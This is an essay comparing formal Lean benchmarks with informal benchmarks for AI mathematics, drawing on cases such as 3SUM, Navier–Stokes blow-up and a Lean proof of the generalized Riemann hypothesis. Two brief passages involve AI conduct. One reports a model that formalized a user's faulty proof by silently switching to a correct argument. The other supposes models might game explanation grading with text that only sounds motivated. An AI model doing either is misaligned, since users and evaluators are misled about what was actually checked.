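A proof that Lean's kernel accepts may still be unsuitable for a shared library such as Mathlib. Library code needs definitions and lemmas general enough for others to use, proofs that a maintainer can follow, and repairs when Lean changes. None of the four benchmarks scores these qualities.

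Pham and colleagues come closest to measuring proof quality, by comparing the length of each successful proof with the length of the original proof. The median ratio was about 16 for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, 7.8 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and 3.6 for Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B. Goedel-Prover-SFT had the lowest ratio, 1.44, but it solved far fewer problems, and probably easier ones. Length is at best a rough measure of quality, because a longer proof with well-chosen lemmas can be easier to read and reuse than a very short one that depends on an obscure automatic search.

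Some projects review AI-written code directly. Tau Ceti, launched in July 2026, is a library of AI-written mathematics that builds on Mathlib. People decide what it should cover, and AI reviewers look for faults using published criteria. This review is closer to a test of library quality than any leaderboard benchmark, but it is used to decide what enters one library and doesn't compare models on common tasks.

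Some lean-eval problem statements now import Tau Ceti, which is evidence that its definitions are useful outside the project. This also makes their accuracy more important, since a wrong definition could make a benchmark problem differ from the mathematics it is meant to state.

Formalizations also need maintenance. The lean-eval instructions list two of the libraries that solvers may import, CFSG and Stacks, as temporarily unusable because they depend on different versions of Lean or Mathlib. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an AI-maintained archive that provides continued upkeep, search and documentation for accepted projects. A benchmark could test maintenance by giving models a finished formalization, updating Mathlib and asking them to repair the formalization while keeping the original theorems intact.

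## Which kind of test is closer to the mathematics researchers want done

Almost every benchmark item, formal or informal, is a problem that someone else chose and stated, whereas choosing the problem is part of the work of research. In a survey with the mathematician Terence Tao as a senior author, Jiang and colleagues describe research as deciding what to ask, framing definitions and conjectures, looking for arguments that help, and explaining results so that others can judge and use them. Mathematicians also need to know which proofs are correct, and those who use proof assistants want good libraries.

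Benchmarks sample this work very unevenly:

| Work | Formal benchmarks | Informal benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof | Yes | Yes if graders read the proof, only partly if they check a final answer |
| Checking a proof | No, the proof assistant does this | Rarely, as when researchers test models as graders |
| Posing a conjecture | Rarely, as in a small experiment in FormalTCS | Not in the main tests |
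| Choosing definitions | Only in a few lean-eval problems | Not in the main tests |
| Explaining a result | No | Only so far as a grader has to follow the proof |
| Building a library | Partly, when the items are lemmas from a library | No |

Some of the missing work would be very hard to score. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, gives the example of Bernhard Riemann, who in 1853 offered Carl Friedrich Gauss three topics for a lecture. Gauss reportedly chose the one Riemann had prepared least. The lecture introduced the general notion of a manifold, which became central to geometry and, decades later, to Einstein's general relativity. Avigad, who credits the point to Matthew Ballard, observes that no reinforcement-learning set-up could have evaluated Riemann's decisions, because their benefits were diffuse and took too long to appear. Benchmarks have the same difficulty, since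 answers must be scored soon after the model gives them.

The debate over formal and informal tests is therefore mostly about finding proofs. Many who have written about it were discussing what mathematicians should value in a proof, but their arguments also apply to testing models.

### Reliability and the case for formal tests

The case for formal tests depends on three claims:

1. Researchers need proofs they can rely on.
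2. Human readers and model judges miss errors in proofs written in ordinary language.
3. A proof assistant does not miss them.

Tsoukalas and colleagues, who built PutnamBench, make a version of this argument against benchmarks that compare only final answers. Ravi and colleagues, who built ProofBench, extend it to written proofs. They point out that a plausible argument may omit a critical case or cite a nonexistent lemma, and that even expert reviewers can miss such errors.

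Thomas Hales, whose Flyspeck project produced a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that he cares most about the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Unreliable proofs can also harm mathematics itself. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, recall that in 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn used a theorem of William Thurston as a warning. Thurston's insight was major, but his proofs were incomplete, and Jaffe and Quinn argued that such a result can become a roadblock for other mathematicians.

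A formal check adds more when the theorem was in doubt. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, point out that nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem before Anthropic formalized it in 13 million lines of Lean. They call the formalization impressive but think the code probably has little lasting value. Reliability is a much better reason to formalize a proof when the theorem is new and few people have read the proof.

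There is good evidence that written proofs contain errors their authors and first readers miss. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, reports that three had been retracted by 12 November because of a sign error, and that none of the three had Lean code. That is a small share of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, but it counts only errors found and acknowledged in the first month.

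The claim that a proof assistant doesn't miss errors needs the most qualification. As Ammanamanchi and colleagues stress, the kernel checks a proof only against its formal statement. In research, just reading that statement can take a lot of work. Buzzard gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, which Axiom's system proved in Lean. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, but it is a much weaker guarantee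 than the one the kernel gives for the proof.

Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code that Buzzard discusses, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the proof of the conjecture was checked in Lean, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed that it was.

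A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra this faulty proof and asked for a Lean version of it:

- The faulty proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and concludes that it is not negative because neither factor is. The factorization is wrong, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1.
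- The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1.

The argument the user wanted to check was wrong, but the theorem is true, and the model proved it in Lean using the correct factorization. This would count as a success on a benchmark, but it is a serious failure for an author who wants to know whether a paper is sound, unless the model also reports the correction.

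Even if all three claims are true, they don't establish that a formal benchmark is the better test of a model. The reliability comes from the checker, so a researcher could take an English proof from one model, use another to translate it into Lean, and get the same assurance about the theorem. The argument shows that research needs formal checking at some stage, but it favours formal benchmarks only if that checking depends on a model's skill in Lean.

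### Ordinary language and the case for informal tests

Mathematicians mostly think and publish in ordinary language, and they read proofs to learn something as well as to be convinced. De Toffoli and Duede distinguish two notions of proof. A mechanical procedure can check a logical proof, such as one written in Lean, without understanding it. An intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, explain to one another and use elsewhere. In the past, logical proofs were usually intelligible too, because nobody could write a very complicated one without first having the ideas. A model can now produce a logical proof that nobody finds intelligible.

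This is a good reason to want readable proofs, but a weaker reason to prefer existing informal benchmarks. Final-answer benchmarks don't require an explanation, and graded-proof benchmarks require an argument that a marker can follow but can give full marks to a clumsy one. Proofs in ordinary language can also be hard to read, and Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues describe most of the written accounts in OpenAI's October release as impenetrable.

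A stronger argument is that formal libraries still leave out large parts of mathematics. The Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous problems in geometry, is an extreme case. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean version that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib just to state the conjecture. Benchmark creators who want to avoid this work will choose other problems. For ProofBench, Ravi and colleagues selected only problems that could be stated and proved with the Mathlib of the time. This made the test fair, but its scores are weak evidence of ability in fields that Mathlib barely covers. An informal benchmark can include those fields immediately if someone can mark the answers.

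The remaining argument is that a lack of skill in Lean can hide mathematical insight, and skill in Lean can replace it. Tests of the same problems in English and Lean support this. Some models found correct arguments that they couldn't express in Lean, while an early version of Goedel-Prover proved theorems on subjects where it could hardly answer a question in English. Bastounis and colleagues add an example in which the written proof and the Lean proof are both correct. The theorem is that if A is a symmetric matrix of real numbers, the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative. The written proof first changes to a basis in which A is diagonal. When asked to translate this proof into Lean, GPT-6 Astra omitted the change of basis and used the fact that the sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of A.

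For a mathematician, the Lean version is arguably better because it is shorter and needs less theory, but it also illustrates that a formal score doesn't show whether a model followed a particular argument. Researchers who want a model that can develop a colleague's idea need a test that checks whether the model used the idea, which a benchmark that accepts any valid proof doesn't do.

### How cheap translation has become

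The usual reply to all these objections is that models can now translate mathematics into Lean at little cost. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, writes that mathematicians can use AI to verify their own papers and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model. Buzzard, who hosted the post on his blog, says he probably wouldn't have believed it in 2024.

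In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) built a system that translates theorems and their proofs into Lean, and tested it on material that had no public Lean version. Claude Code by itself produced translations with the correct meaning for 41.9 per cent of the items. With AIPROVER as an added skill, it succeeded on 79.8 per cent, at an average of $1.55 per attempt. Someone still has to check the translations to find the roughly one in five that failed.

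Results on current research are less encouraging. Jana and colleagues cite ShadowBench, a set of 178 research-level items. The best agent's statements compiled in 61.8 per cent of cases but had the right meaning in only 11.2 per cent, so more than four out of five of the statements that Lean accepted were wrong. They also report that no model had proved more than 20 per cent of the recent research theorems in another benchmark, ArXivLean. Large projects also still require a lot of computation. Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and six billion output tokens.

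The different results suggest that proofs have become easy to translate sooner than statements have. A model can use Lean's error messages to repair a failed proof. But Lean gives no error message when a definition compiles with the wrong meaning, so a person who knows the subject still has to read the definitions.

If translation becomes accurate and takes few resources, the choice between the two kinds of test will matter much less. Weak Lean skills could no longer explain a low formal score, which would answer one of the main objections to formal tests. A formal test would then measure nearly the same thing as an informal test with a perfect grader. Researchers could let models write in whichever language suited the problem and have Lean check the result afterwards. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues hope for something like this in research, with models writing formal proofs as they work and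 using Lean to discard bad reasoning early.

Formal tests are currently closer to research when a proof is new, long and hard to read, and the statement uses definitions that experts have already checked. Informal tests with graded proofs are closer when the field has no suitable library or when the purpose is to try out an idea quickly. Final-answer tests are the furthest from research because they don't require a proof, which a mathematician needs to establish a result.

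### Open problems as a measure

Another view is that solving open problems is a better measure than either kind of benchmark, because neither resembles research closely enough. Open problems have no published solution to memorize, and mathematicians chose them because they wanted to know the answer.

Many such results now exist, and Lean FRO keeps a dated list of those connected to Lean. In October 2025, a Lean proof written largely by a model resolved Erdős Problem 707. In May 2026, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof Nexus had autonomously solved nine Erdős problems. In September, GPT-6 Astra helped show that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, a smaller bound than the previous one.

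A list of successes doesn't give a success rate, however, because it leaves out the problems the models failed to solve. It also doesn't record how much help people gave. Open problems vary enormously in difficulty, since some are open only because few people have worked on them. Two models can't be compared fairly on the same open problem either, because it is no longer open once one of them has solved it and the proof is public.

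Some problems thought to be open already have a solution in the literature. Jiang and colleagues mention a study of AI work on the Erdős problems that separates results based on existing literature from other kinds of progress. Finding a forgotten proof is useful to mathematicians, but it is a different achievement from discovering a new one. Jiang and colleagues also argue that benchmark scores, library contributions, completed formalizations and solutions to open problems should not be treated as steps on a single scale. For a research claim, they want separate evidence on several points, including whether the statement is faithful, what humans contributed, and whether the result is original and significant.

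Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 124 only in a weaker form than Erdős had intended. Formal statements of open problems can contain the same errors as benchmark statements, and may be more prone to them, because there is no known proof against which to test the translation.

Despite these limits, results on open problems can establish that a model is capable of something, which no score on solved problems can do. They can also show how finding, checking and explaining a proof work together in practice.

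### 3SUM and the value of a second explanation

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. For decades nobody found a method with a smaller exponent, and computer scientists used the assumption that none exists to argue that many other problems are hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the assumption with an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. The paper also refuted a similar assumption about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network.

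The work was divided as follows:

- Claude discovered the algorithm.
- Alman and Vassilevska Williams worked to understand it, simplified and strengthened it, derived further consequences and wrote the paper.
- Claude verified the paper's main results in Lean.

The central idea is a faster way to multiply two matrices, or tables of numbers, when only some entries of the product are needed. The algorithm follows a known method of fast multiplication but skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried this approach with other multiplication methods and failed. The approach works with an identity of Arnold Schönhage, which allows a large share of the operations to be skipped. Theorems that people had proved over many years extend the improvement to 3SUM and dozens of other problems.

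Within weeks, other researchers found a simpler method. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) avoids matrix multiplication by treating numbers as sets. In binary, 5 is 101 and 2 is 010. They have no 1s in the same position, so combining their 1s gives 111, which is 7, the correct sum. This fails for 3 (011) and 1 (001) because both have a 1 in the last position, so combining them gives 011, which is 3 instead of 4.

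Chan and colleagues therefore scramble the numbers at random and repeat the search many times. If three numbers solve the problem, the relevant pair has a good chance of having no 1s in common in at least one round. The algorithm can then find the pair by looking for sets that fit together, a well-studied task. The whole solution takes about five pages, while Alman and Vassilevska Williams needed about 18 to explain their main step alone.

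The simpler explanation also led to a new theorem. The k-SUM problem is to find k numbers, rather than three, that add up to zero. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed the corresponding assumption for larger k as an open question, and their matrix method doesn't seem to extend to it. Chan and colleagues refuted the assumption for every odd k by adapting their own method. They call this result an unintended by-product and say that conceptual understanding and better exposition may now matter more than small improvements.

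Chan and colleagues mention in a footnote that they had found another solution to 3SUM online, which a model had written and Lean had verified. It appeared to use the same kind of set calculation, but nobody had written an account of the ideas. That solution is correct, so it would rightly earn full marks on a formal benchmark. But only the version written for readers contains the theorem about k-SUM and an explanation that other people can extend.

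### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had proved that their solutions can blow up, meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. It published a long paper and a Lean formalization. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues consider the written proof mostly incomprehensible, but because of the Lean proof they have little doubt that the result is correct. Human readers alone could not have confirmed the result quickly.

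The paper and the Lean code differ in some details. Bastounis and colleagues examined Lemma 8.6, which bounds the size of a function and its derivatives in terms of another function. To bound a given number of derivatives of the first function, the written lemma needs four more derivatives of the second. The closest Lean theorem needs five more, so it is weaker. It was still enough for Lean to accept the final result, but a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 as printed can't rely on Lean for it. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is correct.

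In November three more results appeared on the same day. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked them by how well people had "digested" them:

| Result | Written proof | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity | A paper that people can read | In Lean |
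| Blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force | A paper with a clear strategy that needs more work | In Lean |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | None | In Lean |

The Riemann hypothesis describes where a certain function equals zero, and much of what mathematicians know about the distribution of prime numbers depends on it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the generalized version with Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten pages an hour, one person would need over 12 years of full-time work to read them.

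Checking the Lean proof took about a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers answered four questions that Buzzard had posed the week before:

1. Is the formal statement correct? It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
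3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent programs, one of them comparator, confirmed that it does.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

This is the best example so far of what formal proof can do for research. No grader could have marked the written version, so it could not have earned credit on an informal benchmark that relied on one. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the statement is short and uses only definitions that Mathlib already had. The same four questions would be much harder to answer for the Hodge conjecture.

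An example of informal checking came the same day, when Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

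This supports the view that human readers can take a long time to find errors in a long proof, and it weakens the claim that model judges miss them. But if the models had found no errors, nobody would have accepted that as evidence comparable to a Lean proof. Models are already valuable for finding errors in written mathematics, but a proof assistant is still the better way to establish that there are none.

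Mathematicians now have to work out why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Tao's first impression, based on early analysis, was that the proof uses much of modern number theory, and he expected people to take some time to digest it. Torres also reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks extracting the ideas will take years. In October, Avigad had written that AI solutions to open problems all seemed to combine available techniques, and that models were not yet producing deeper new ideas. The Riemann proof may be a counterexample, but it is hard to tell until somebody understands it.

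### Whether a test could measure understanding

Some mathematicians worry that correct proofs without explanations could slow a field down. Tao (2026) made this argument about Navier–Stokes on 3 September, just before OpenAI's announcement. He valued the problem as a source of new mathematics and feared that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil it for this purpose. He wrote that the problem was not important for its direct physical applications, because engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their simulations work.

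It is too early to say whether this has happened. The 3SUM case is evidence against it, because researchers simplified and extended the result within weeks. But Alman and Vassilevska Williams had first worked hard to make Claude's algorithm understandable. The outcome might have been different if they had released only the Lean code.

Work on sphere packing supports the concern about unreadable code. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's theorems on packing spheres in higher dimensions, while a team of mathematicians was still working on its own version. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues report that the team tried to clean up the AI-generated code for the eight-dimensional theorem, but concluded that throwing it away and starting again was better, still with plenty of help from AI. Buzzard is also continuing his own formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem,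 although Anthropic's already exists. He explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Anthropic's version follows a 1995 account of the original proof, while his project formalizes a more modern one. In both cases, the people who wanted to build on the theorem needed a different formalization from the one that existed.

Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes giving explanations more academic credit. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) contrasts a proof with what he calls a motivated explanation, which is meant to show how someone would think of the idea. A proof can begin with a definition that seems to come from nowhere, whereas a motivated explanation introduces the definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves. Such an explanation may even start with a simple but wrong idea and then show how to correct it.

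By this standard, GPT-4o's proof of Putnam problem 1988 B1, which just gives values for x, y and z, is complete but explains nothing. A motivated explanation would point out that three unknowns are hard to handle, suggest trying z = 1 to remove one, and show that the remaining expression factors as (x + 1)(y + 1). The values of x and y then follow, and a student could use the same method on another problem.

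Sanderson accepts that no program can check an explanation as Lean checks a proof. He thinks people can still judge explanations fairly consistently by asking, at each new idea, whether it is clear where the idea came from. Benchmark creators could put this question in a marking scheme. First Proof, a test that Jiang and colleagues mention, offers some precedent because it assesses correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The marks would be less consistent than Lean's checks, and a model might learn to write text that merely sounds well motivated.

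A stricter test would measure what readers can do with an explanation. Researchers could give one group of students or models a bare Lean proof and another a written account of the same theorem, then ask both to solve a related problem that the original argument doesn't cover. The extension from 3SUM to k-SUM would have been a good test question because it was open, had a definite answer, and was much easier to solve with the right explanation of 3SUM.
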